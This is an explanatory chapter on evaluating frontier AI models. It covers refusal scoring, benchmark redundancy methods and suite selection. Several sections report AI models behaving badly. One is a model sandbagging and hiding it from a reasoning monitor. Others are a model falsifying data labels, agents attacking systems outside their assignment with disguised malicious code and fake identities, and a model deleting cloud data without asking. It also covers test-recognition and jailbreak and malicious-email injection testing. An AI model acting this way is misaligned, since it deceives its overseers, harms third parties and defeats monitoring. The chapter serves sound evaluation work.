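Underestimating a model's dangerous capabilities is a more serious mistake than overestimating them. Refusals make underestimation likely because graders normally mark a refusal as a wrong answer.

One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print. The company's warning threshold is 80%, based on the answers experts most often gave. Astra scored 63.3%, but it refused or only partly answered many of the questions. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold.

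That adjustment gives an upper limit, since the model might not have known every answer it withheld. SecureBio instead leaves out refused questions, which would give Astra 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86.4%. A third approach is to test a helpful-only version, which isn't trained to refuse. That version doesn't always score higher. In predicting how mutations change a protein, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI used the higher result, which is the cautious choice here.

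A model could also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. This is evidence that Astra can sandbag when instructed, but it doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted. Still, OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly, which weakens safety claims based only on a low score.

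### Hard cases and ordinary traffic

OpenAI used to test for disallowed content, such as harassment and extremism, with its Standard evaluations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company introduced its Production Benchmarks to keep measuring progress after those tests had become relatively saturated. The new items represent difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well.

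GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on the hard harassment items, meaning it broke the rules on 17.8% of them. That is a poor estimate of how often the model breaks the rules in ordinary use, because most users never start such conversations. To estimate that rate, OpenAI took recent conversations representative of normal traffic, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. It then used automatic labels to flag replies that seemed to violate a policy. The estimated rate for harassment was about 0.056% of conversation turns, more than 300 times lower than the error rate on the hard items.

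OpenAI calls this second method experimental and warns that its estimates are sometimes badly biased. Still, an evaluator with access to real conversations should report results from both methods, because the hard items show whether a new model handles known problems better, and the traffic sample gives a rough idea of how often users will see a violation.

Choosing items that older models failed also favors new models in the comparison. A new model may make just as many mistakes, but in places the benchmark doesn't test. The static jailbreak test has the same problem because its prompts were meant to beat earlier models, so the 91.5-point gap between Sol and Astra is a poor measure of how much safer Astra is in general. The gap does reflect more than practice on familiar attacks, because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

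Evaluators should also read the transcripts after any sudden drop in a score. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score can rise without any work on safety, as Ren and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined models' results on ordinary benchmarks into one capabilities score, then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks followed it. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore present the gains from training a bigger model as progress on safety.

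Scores for truthfulness, alignment and resistance to fixed attacks rose strongly with capability, while scores for bias, calibration and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model were much less correlated with it. More capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and weaponization risk.

A safety benchmark whose scores rise with capability can still be useful. If larger models really are more truthful, their users benefit, whatever the cause. The correlation only undermines the claim that safety work produced the improvement.

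These findings describe the models of 2024, and some of OpenAI's recent results don't fit them. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, is not clearly better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its best result on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks, was 22.1%, compared with 30.3% for the older model. But OpenAI reports that it resisted 85.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, while the older model resisted 5.8%. Luna scored 11.6% on ExploitGym and resisted 73.8% of the jailbreaks. Training against jailbreaks seems to have affected resistance far more than capability did.

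Results for three of one company's models, tested on prompts designed to make older models fail, are not enough to refute a general pattern. But they suggest that evaluators should recheck the correlation between general capability and safety scores for each benchmark and each generation of models. The simplest check is to compare models with similar scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding. If their safety scores differ widely, general capability is unlikely to be the reason.

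### What a run without failures can show

When a benchmark tests conduct, one bad run can matter more than the average score. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that in 10 of them, agents had taken a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. The institute declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models, even though 92% of the runs had gone as intended, a rate that would be excellent on most agentic benchmarks. The instructions may have contributed to the problem because, according to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the open internet.

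Since rare failures matter so much, an evaluator needs to know how many a clean test could have missed. Suppose the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

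n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 such trials, the bound is 1%. The model may never fail, but the result is also compatible with 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a failure. If the test produces one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two failures it becomes about 6.3.

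Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task. A test of only 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of finding no falsification. When Apollo used prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, it found no false labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper bound on the falsification rate at 0.015% for that task and those prompts.

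The 3/n formula gives too low an upper bound when trials aren't independent. OpenAI tested dots, its always-on agents powered by Astra, with malicious emails that an attacker model kept rewriting in response to the agent's behavior. None of the 2,638 attempts succeeded, which would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.11% if the attempts were independent. But they belonged to only 100 chains, and each email in a chain built on the ones before it. Treating each chain as one trial raises the upper bound to 3% of chains. The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test, so it doesn't cover how the agent handles a bank transfer.

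### Does Astra stay within its assignment?

The honeypot test in the table is OpenAI's new measure of whether a model exceeds its authorized scope. In each ExploitGym problem, the model must break into a particular program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and hid a second flag in a nearby system outside the assignment, such as a vulnerable internal store of software packages. Getting that flag takes substantial effort, so a model is unlikely to do it by accident. The model should recognize that the other system is off limits and leave it alone, even when it can't solve the assigned problem.

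Without production safeguards, Sol often attacked the second system. OpenAI reported a rate of 48.2% on Astra's launch page. The system card lists 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort and 59.6% on a slightly updated version of the test. Astra's rate was zero in all three, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases. The gap between the models is very large whichever figure for Sol is used, but anyone quoting the result should say which version it came from.

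OpenAI designed the test after its agents attacked Hugging Face while working on similar problems. It says it didn't build training exercises to target the test, although Astra's training did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions on other tasks. OpenAI also cautions that the test covers only two planted systems during unusually hard challenges, so Astra's result of zero is limited evidence about its behavior elsewhere.

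UK AISI's results show why that caution is necessary. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. In some runs, Astra attacked unrelated open-source software projects. For example, it disguised malicious code as a helpful contribution and created fake identities to deceive the developers. It behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

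In September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models, although on OpenAI's test it was much better than its predecessor at staying in scope. Both results can be correct because the two tests present different temptations. A suite should therefore include at least two conduct tests from different groups. The evaluator should also publish the exact instructions, since stating the scope more clearly reduced the rate by a factor of 30.

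### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave well in a conduct test because it has recognized that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Evaluators usually measure this awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, graders or simulations.

Models seem to recognize artificial scenarios as tests more often. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees, with another model simulating the tools, and had Astra continue from a fixed point in each. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. In Apollo's six test environments, the rate was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, and Astra's rose to 50.6% at maximum effort. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that low rates of misbehavior in them were not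 substantial evidence that Astra was aligned or misaligned.

If a model recognizes half of its tests and always behaves well when it does, only 150 of 300 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the 3/n upper bound rises from 1% to 2%. Even 2% is optimistic, because a model can recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning. This is a particular concern with Astra, which tends to write less of its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. When OpenAI asked models to follow rules such as alternating capital and small letters in their reasoning, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%.

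OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested could explain Astra's good results in the replayed coding tasks. Astra had 34 serious flags, for actions such as deleting cloud data without asking, which is 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer, so awareness stated in the reasoning doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI can't rule out unstated awareness.

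Evaluation awareness also makes bad results harder to interpret. Astra often considered whether UK AISI's environment was simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in it. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly identifies them as fake, the test is much weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. But UK AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of scope.

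Evaluators can reduce the problem by building tests from real work and checking how realistic they look. In OpenAI's replay, a judge model compared the original run with the simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would have meant it couldn't tell them apart. Evaluators should also publish the awareness rate next to every conduct score, with separate failure rates for runs with and without signs of awareness. If those failure rates differ sharply, the overall score is a poor guide to how the model will behave with customers.

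### Questions that need people

Written questions can only approximate a test of whether a model would help a beginner make a biological weapon, because that depends on what people can do in a laboratory with its advice. Astra exceeded the warning threshold on three of OpenAI's four tests of laboratory knowledge. As a precaution, OpenAI therefore treats Astra as High capability in biology, but says laboratory studies with people could change that conclusion.

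In an uplift study, researchers can randomly assign beginners to work with or without the model on a safe substitute for the dangerous procedure. If 30% succeed with the model and 20% without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. A benchmark can't supply the 20% figure, because it has no group of people working without the model. For the same reason, it can't answer other questions about how a model changes what people do.

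Experts need to check claims about attacks on real, well-protected systems. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects that memorization inflated the score. In one task, the model couldn't exploit its assigned flaw, so it used a different known flaw from memory.

OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and let it look for unknown flaws without suggesting any ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack. The experts found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. An automatic grader might well have recorded a success after the first 29 hours. Irregular tested a different set of targets and saw no successful attacks on the fully hardened ones. How dangerous the model appears therefore depends partly on which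 protections the experts require the target to have.

A fixed set of prompts tests only for known jailbreaks, so finding new ones requires red-teaming, in which testers attack the system as a real opponent would. Four private organizations tried to break Astra's safeguards and could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks. The company added protections against them. OpenAI also reruns old jailbreaks on new models, so those that red-teamers discover can become part of a regression benchmark.

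## Why a varied suite beats the largest one, and how to choose it

Using every sound benchmark from the last three sections would mean running about 40, as many as there are rows on Astra's launch page. Many would rank models in nearly the same order, and each would cost money, take time to check and add another chance of a fluke result. Researchers have measured this overlap in tables of past scores. Their results are a reason not to use the longest possible list, but they are a poor guide to which benchmarks a particular release needs.

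### Predicting the scores nobody has measured

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores from launch pages, system cards, model cards and leaderboards. They kept the models with at least 15 scores and the benchmarks with at least eight, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 model-benchmark pairs (23.3%) had a score. They then tested how well the known scores predict the missing ones.

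Their method, BenchPress, uses matrix completion, a technique developed for recommending films and products to people based on their past ratings. It has five steps:

1. Convert each percentage s to ln(s / (100 − s)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 90% to 95% counts as a bigger step than going from 50% to 55%.
2. Rescale each benchmark to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that easy and hard tests are comparable.
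3. Make a first guess for each empty cell from the model's average and the benchmark's average.
4. Give each model two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and use them to correct the guess. The program starts with random values, adjusts the models' numbers to fit the known scores, then adjusts the benchmarks' numbers, and repeats until the values settle.
5. Convert the results back to percentages.

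Steps 3 and 4 together give

predicted value = model average + benchmark average − overall average + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

Suppose a model's average is 0.8 and the other two averages are 0, so the first guess is 0.8. If the model's numbers are 0.5 and −1 and the benchmark's are 0.2 and 0.5, the correction is (0.5 × 0.2) + (−1 × 0.5) = −0.4, and the prediction falls to 0.4. If the benchmark's converted scores had an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1 before step 2, the correction lowers the predicted score from 77% to 69%.

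The program doesn't label the two factors, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpreted them by examining the completed table. The main factor tracked general capability, and all 133 benchmarks contributed to it in the same direction. The second separated long-context and coding benchmarks from web search and competition mathematics. It didn't sort models by strength; for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked above the much newer GPT-5.5.

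The researchers chose two factors because predictions of hidden scores were most accurate with two and got worse with more. Two factors also explained over 90% of the variation between models in parts of the table with no gaps. This result is weaker than it sounds because the gap-free part with 13 benchmarks contains only six models. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so two factors were bound to explain a lot.

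With half of each model's scores hidden, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 percentage points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos then searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest and found GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, the Codeforces programming-contest rating and ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. With these five, the median error was 3.93 points. A cheaper set, which keeps GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro but replaces the other three with mathematics and coding tests, had a median error of 4.55 points.

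The 3.93 figure somewhat understates the error because it counts the five measured scores as predictions with zero error. The average model has only 31 scores in the table, so these five can make up as much as 16% of the total. The researchers also chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error. In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 models, using only models released before each one and five of its own scores picked at random. The median error rose to 4.83 points, again counting the known scores as having zero error.

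### Counting the independent differences

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) summarizes the overlap as one number, the effective dimensionality (ED) of a set of scores. ED estimates how many independent ways the models differ in their scores.

Take three benchmarks and scale each one's scores to a variance of 1, so that the total variance is 3. Then find the weighted combination of the three scores on which the models differ most, using weights whose squares add up to 1. The variance of that combination is the first eigenvalue, λ₁. The second eigenvalue, λ₂, is the variance of the combination that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. Then

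ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …)

If the eigenvalues are 2.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the square of their sum is 3² = 9 and the sum of their squares is 6.76 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 6.86, so the ED is 9 / 6.86, or about 1.3. The three benchmarks therefore measure little more than one independent difference between models. Three unrelated benchmarks would have eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1 and an ED of 3, while three that always ranked and spaced the models identically would have an ED of 1.

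The formula also shows why a longer list can add so little. If every pair among p benchmarks has the same correlation r, it simplifies to

ED = p / (1 + (p − 1)r²)

When every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.8, three benchmarks have an ED of 1.32, ten have 1.48 and a hundred have 1.55. Adding more benchmarks of this kind cannot raise the ED above 1.56. But adding one unrelated benchmark to the three in the example gives a fourth eigenvalue of 1 and raises the ED from 1.3 to 2.0, which is a larger increase than adding 97 similar benchmarks would give.

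Sha and Zhao applied ED to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average score on six benchmarks. The leaderboard's ED was 1.7. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the ED by less than 0.02, because BBH, a reasoning benchmark, ranked the models in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.96). Removing IFEval, a test of following instructions, changed it by 0.30, more than removing any other benchmark.

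The subjects a benchmark covers are a poor guide to its variety. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, from biology to economics, but a model that is good at one is almost always good at the others. The average correlation between scores on different subjects is 0.95, and the subjects' ED is 1.1.

Overlap also makes an average score fragile, because the average counts the shared ability several times. Sha and Zhao reweighted the six benchmarks at random 10,000 times, and the leading model changed in 38% of the trials. When they kept the weights close to equal, it still changed in 12%. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics. Dropping MMLU-Pro hardly affected the ED but moved that model to fourth place.

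*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) found a similar effect in 12 tests of spatial reasoning and other skills that robots need. Two pairs of tests were near-duplicates, and merging each pair into one column moved 22 of the 51 models by three or more places in the ranking. A developer who publishes results from four similar coding benchmarks and one factuality test also gives readers a picture skewed toward coding, even without averaging the scores.

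### Why five benchmarks aren't enough

An evaluator could fill in a typical scorecard by running the five best predictors and estimating the rest, but the decisions before a release require more than that.

A median error of four points is larger than many of the differences that matter at a launch. Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 2.4 points on OSWorld 2.0 and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.3 points on DeepSWE. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also checked whether their predictions put pairs of models in the right order on each benchmark. The order was right for 92.1% of pairs at least five points apart and for 83.8% of all pairs that weren't tied. Working backwards from the number of pairs in each group, the figure for closer pairs must be somewhere around 56%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. (This is only a rough estimate, because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks.)

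The largest errors also have little effect on the median, yet a pre-release check exists largely to catch surprises. The five best predictors test knowledge, reasoning and contest programming. Suppose a late stage of training damages a model's ability to use tools. Its scores on those five could stay normal, so BenchPress would predict a normal score on Terminal-Bench as well. Real models can be this uneven. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, scores 1.6 points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on GPQA Diamond but 36.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

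Predictions may be more useful as an alarm. If a measured score is far from the predicted one, the evaluator has a reason to look for a broken scaffold, contamination or a real change in the model. But this only works for benchmarks the evaluator has run.

Safety is the largest gap. Only one of the 133 columns in the BenchPress table is labelled as a safety benchmark, so the table can't show whether knowledge and reasoning scores predict refusals or conduct. Their success in predicting other columns is no reason to assume that they do. Smola (2026) found in *Submodular Benchmark Selection* that benchmarks a program chose without considering a particular group of tests predicted that group no better than randomly chosen ones.

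The amount of overlap also depends on which models are in the table. The models in BenchPress range from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5.5, and almost any benchmark will rank GPT-5.5 above Llama 3.2 1B. Much of the apparent agreement between benchmarks comes from such easy comparisons. An evaluator comparing two frontier models needs to know how much the benchmarks overlap among models of similar strength.

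Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard's models by average score and calculated the ED for successive groups of 500. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that the best models had more varied training, with some developers focusing on reasoning and others on following instructions. If that also holds for today's frontier models, a table of all models will make benchmarks look more interchangeable than they are among the strongest. The correlation between scores on MATH and on the reasoning test MuSR even changed sign, from about 0.5 across all 4,576 models to −0.64 in a selection of 188 mostly well-known ones.

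Many of the scores also come from the model's own developer, who chose the benchmarks, settings and results to report. Zeng and Papailiopoulos put the share at about four in five in one part of their paper and about half in another. They acknowledge that BenchPress predicts what the public record would suggest, which may differ from what a controlled test would find.

### Uniqueness or noise

A benchmark whose scores can't be predicted from those of the other benchmarks may measure something new, or it may just be noisy. Adding a fourth benchmark with random scores could have raised the ED from 1.3 to 2.0, just as adding the unrelated one did.

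Small benchmarks are especially likely to mislead in this way. On a 30-item benchmark where the models average 50%, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 9.1 points. If the models' true scores also have a standard deviation of 9.1 points, half of the variance in the measured scores is noise. No other benchmark could explain more than the remaining half, even one that measured the same ability without error. With 300 items of the same kind, the noise would fall to about 9% of the variance.

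Navasardyan and Davtyan predicted each of their 12 tests from the other 11 and found that RealWorldQA and BLINK were among the hardest to predict, with 32% and 38% of their variance explained. They think these tests add distinct information, but acknowledge that noise could also make them hard to predict. Their rule for choosing benchmarks multiplies the spread of a test's scores by the share of variance that the tests already chosen can't explain. By this measure, four tests retained 78.5% of the total value. But noise increases both the spread and the unexplained share, so the rule can favor a noisy test.

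An evaluator with item-level results can check for this by splitting the items randomly into halves and scoring every model on each half. If the halves correlate strongly with each other but weakly with the other benchmarks, the test probably measures something different. If the halves barely correlate, the evaluator should find a longer or better test of the same construct before giving it a row.

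### Greedy and submodular selection

A program can choose the benchmarks from a table of past scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a greedy search, which adds one benchmark at a time. It first tries each of the 133 benchmarks alone and keeps the one that gives the smallest prediction error. It then tries each of the other 132 alongside the first, keeps the best, and continues. Choosing five this way takes 655 trials, while checking every possible set of five would take about 321 million.

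Greedy search can miss two benchmarks that are useful only together. This seems to matter little in practice, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos got nearly the same results with more exhaustive searches. But their method doesn't guarantee that the greedy set is close to the best one.

Smola gets such a guarantee by changing what the search tries to maximize. A measure of a suite's value is submodular if a benchmark never adds more to a suite than it would to a subset of that suite. This captures redundancy, since a chemistry test adds less to a suite that already has one. If the measure is submodular, is zero for an empty suite and never falls as the suite grows, greedy search always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible value.

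The measure that Smola recommends is called facility location, after the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer is near one. The program finds each benchmark's highest correlation with any selected benchmark, counts negative correlations as zero, and adds up the results. Suppose two coding tests, A and B, have a correlation of 0.9, and a refusal test, C, has a correlation of 0.1 with each:

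| Selected | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.9 |

After choosing A, the program adds C, because A already covers B well. It would also add C if C were random numbers whose correlations happened to be 0.1, so the evaluator has to check reliability first.

Smola tested this on 11 tables of scores, each time choosing benchmarks with one group of models and predicting the scores of others. Within the margin of error, facility location did at least as well as random choice and two older methods, based on entropy and mutual information. It was significantly better than each of them in about half of the 32 comparisons. A greedy search that directly minimizes prediction error, similar to Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method, was practically as good and sometimes very slightly better.

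The advantage over random choice can be small. In Smola's scores from 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, five subjects chosen by facility location explained 91.9% of the variance in the remaining subjects, compared with 89.0% for five random subjects. The gap was wider with only one subject, at 86.0% against 75.1%.

On an earlier version of the BenchPress table, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, no selection method was significantly better than choosing benchmarks at random. The program that minimized prediction error estimated that its five benchmarks would explain 75.6% of the variance, but its predictions for new models were slightly worse than guessing each benchmark's average. Too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well.

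This seems to conflict with Zeng and Papailiopoulos's finding that their greedy sets clearly beat random ones. But they measured that advantage on the same table they had used to choose the sets, so some of it may be specific to that table. Smola used a smaller table and a simpler prediction method, so the disagreement doesn't show that BenchPress fails. It is still a reason not to treat GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and the other three as a permanent list, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos themselves recommend repeating the selection whenever the table changes.

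Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on reducing the cost of benchmarks and gave similar advice. Because relationships between benchmarks may not hold for new models, they recommended checking predictions on models that weren't used to build the prediction method and directly running the parts of the suite where predictions are unreliable.

An algorithm is therefore best used to help choose among the optional benchmarks. With Smola's method, the evaluator can put the required benchmarks in the suite first and have the program choose the rest, and the properties behind the guarantee still hold.

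### A selection procedure

An evaluator can choose a suite in five steps:

1. List the decisions that the results will inform. For each one, write down who makes it and what result would change it.
2. Fix the rows that those decisions require, such as a test named in the company's safety policy. These stay in the suite even if other benchmarks seem to predict them.
3. For each remaining construct, choose the best-measured test: one with sound items, a validated grader, room for improvement and little contamination.
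4. Add another row only if a plausible result would change a decision, or if the row carries reliable information that the others lack.
5. Add up the cost, including repeated trials and the time needed to read transcripts, and make cuts if necessary.

The first step, stating what the evaluation is for, narrows the choice of benchmarks the most. The purpose has to be specific, because a goal like "measure coding ability" doesn't rule anything out. If the purpose is to decide whether to make the model the default in a coding assistant, the evaluator needs realistic coding tasks, the assistant's own scaffold and a score for the current default.

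Correlations can help with step 4. Sha and Zhao suggest treating two benchmarks as possible duplicates when their correlation is above 0.9, and adding a new benchmark only when its highest correlation with the existing ones is below 0.7. These thresholds are useful for flagging benchmarks to examine more closely, but they aren't enough to justify dropping or adding one. Even at a correlation of 0.9, one benchmark leaves 19% of the variance in the other unexplained, and a serious weakness in a new model could fall within that 19%.

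The two conditions in step 4 can also conflict. Every model so far may get a perfect score on a test of whether an agent deletes files without permission. The test's correlation with other benchmarks is then undefined, and it adds nothing to the ED. It still belongs in the suite, because a single failure could delay the release.

If the suite costs too much, the evaluator should try shortening benchmarks before dropping required ones. In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) cut HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark of about 10,000 items, to a twenty-fifth of its size while keeping every model within 5% of its original rank. This method needs item-level results from many earlier models, and it suits large question sets much better than a benchmark with 108 long tasks.

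For optional rows, the program should also consider the cost of running each one. When Smola limited the budget to 1% of MMLU's questions, a version of facility location that accounted for the number of questions per subject explained 83.6% of the variance, compared with 37.3% for the version that ignored it. However, the version that accounts for question counts has a weaker guarantee, of about 32% of the best possible value.

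### An example release

Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose model that it expects to compete with Astra. The company sells a coding assistant and an agent that operates office software, and it wants to advertise a context window of a million tokens. The model's training data extends past October 2026. The previous model has strict biology safeguards, and the new one will have them regardless of its scores.

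The company has to decide who can use the model's hacking abilities, whether its safeguards work well enough, and whether its agents can work without supervision. It also has to decide whether to switch its two products to the new model, and what it can claim about facts, long documents and mathematics. The procedure could lead to these ten rows:

| Benchmark | What the company reports | Reason for including it |
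|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | Challenges solved by a version that doesn't refuse | A high score would restrict access to hacking abilities |
| BioTIER | Harmful requests refused and harmless ones allowed | Shows whether the biology safeguards stop the right requests |
| Jailbreaks saved from earlier red-teaming | Share resisted in each area of risk | A fall would mean that old attacks work again |
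| Honeypot test modelled on OpenAI's | Runs with an attack outside the assignment | A failure would rule out unsupervised agents |
| UK AISI's simulation with internet access | The same, for each version of the instructions | Tests a different temptation and comes from an outside group |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Average score and pass^5 | Main evidence for switching the coding assistant |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Full completion and partial credit | Main evidence for switching the office agent |
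| AA-Omniscience, without search | Correct, wrong and declined answers | Shows how far customers can rely on unsourced answers |
| MRCR, eight needles | Score for each length band up to a million tokens | Needed to advertise the full context window |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Problems solved and the cost of each | Needed to claim research-level mathematics |

This list includes none of the five best predictors in the BenchPress study. Those five are good at estimating a model's general level, which the company will already know roughly from testing checkpoints. Half of the list covers safety, where the public tables give the least reason to rely on prediction.

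Both conduct tests check whether an agent attacks systems outside its assignment, but Astra's results on OpenAI's test and UK AISI's pointed in opposite directions, so one can't replace the other. The company can't run UK AISI's test by itself, so it has to arrange access with the institute well before the launch.

The suite keeps both Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, even if their scores turn out to be strongly correlated, because they inform decisions about different products, and a model could be ready for one product but not the other. Running each Terminal-Bench task five times also measures reliability without adding another benchmark.

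The company should run as many of these rows as possible on its previous model, with the same settings, to check for regressions. Too few models have public scores on the safety rows to calculate this suite's ED sensibly yet, so the case for its variety rests on the differences among the rows' constructs and decisions.

Two of the rows are expensive. One pass through OSWorld 2.0 would cost about $7,800 at Claude Opus 4.8's cost per task, and the 51 Erdős problems left for a model trained after October would cost at most $15,300 at the standard spending limit. If the company does not plan to make a claim about mathematics, it should drop the Erdős row first, since no other decision depends on it.

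The suite leaves out several well-known benchmarks. GPQA Diamond and BrowseComp can barely separate the leading models. FrontierMath Tier 4 has the same problem for a model at Astra's level, though it would replace the Erdős problems if the new model is much weaker. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro have too many broken tasks. DeepSWE doesn't separate Astra from Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Terminal-Bench 4.0 does. MMLU-Pro and the telecom part of τ²-bench are still worth running during development as regression checks.

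The suite also omits a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology knowledge, because the company will apply its strict biology safeguards whatever the score. If its policy had a higher level with further restrictions, the company would need experts and possibly a study with human participants to decide whether the model had reached it. The suite would include customer-service tasks only if the company sold a customer-service agent.

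Humanity's Last Exam and GDP.pdf came closest to being included. Humanity's Last Exam can still separate some leading models, but with search enabled it partly measures the search tools, and AA-Omniscience gives more direct evidence about wrong answers. GDP.pdf is closer than MRCR to what office customers do, but the suite includes MRCR because the company wants to make a claim about million-token contexts. If the company dropped that claim, GDP.pdf should replace MRCR.

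## The scaffold, the checkpoint and the other run settings

A model can get very different scores on the same benchmark items depending on the scaffold, the exact version of the model and its safeguards, how long it thinks, and the computers and services that run the test. An evaluator should choose these settings before the first trial and record them with the score.

### What a scaffold controls

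The system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the task, such as to plan ahead, test its work or keep its changes small. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that checks code quality as well as whether the code works, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a message telling it to avoid unneeded test files and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI says it didn't optimize the message for the test. But Astra scored 53.3% on the main set and Claude Opus 5 scored 53.4%, so even a slight effect from the message could change their order.

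Tools determine what the model can do, and more tools aren't always better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects published examples of how tools change scores. The software company Vercel reported that an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after it cut the agent's tools from 15 to two. On SWE-bench Pro, adding a search assistant to an otherwise identical scaffold raised scores by about two points, enough to reverse the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

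Memory is what the scaffold keeps for the model between steps or sessions, such as a file of notes. When the conversation in a long task outgrows the context window, many scaffolds use compaction, which replaces earlier material with a summary. If the summary leaves out why a fix failed, the model may try the same fix again. But without compaction, some tasks would have to end early. On BrowseComp, Anthropic let Claude Mythos 5 use up to 10 million tokens, ten times its context window, by compacting the conversation at 200,000 tokens.

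Retry rules can lower or raise a model's score. A scaffold that ends the trial at the first badly formatted tool request gives a 0 to a model that might have corrected itself. A scaffold that restarts failed tasks from the beginning inflates the score, because its "single-attempt" result is closer to pass@2.

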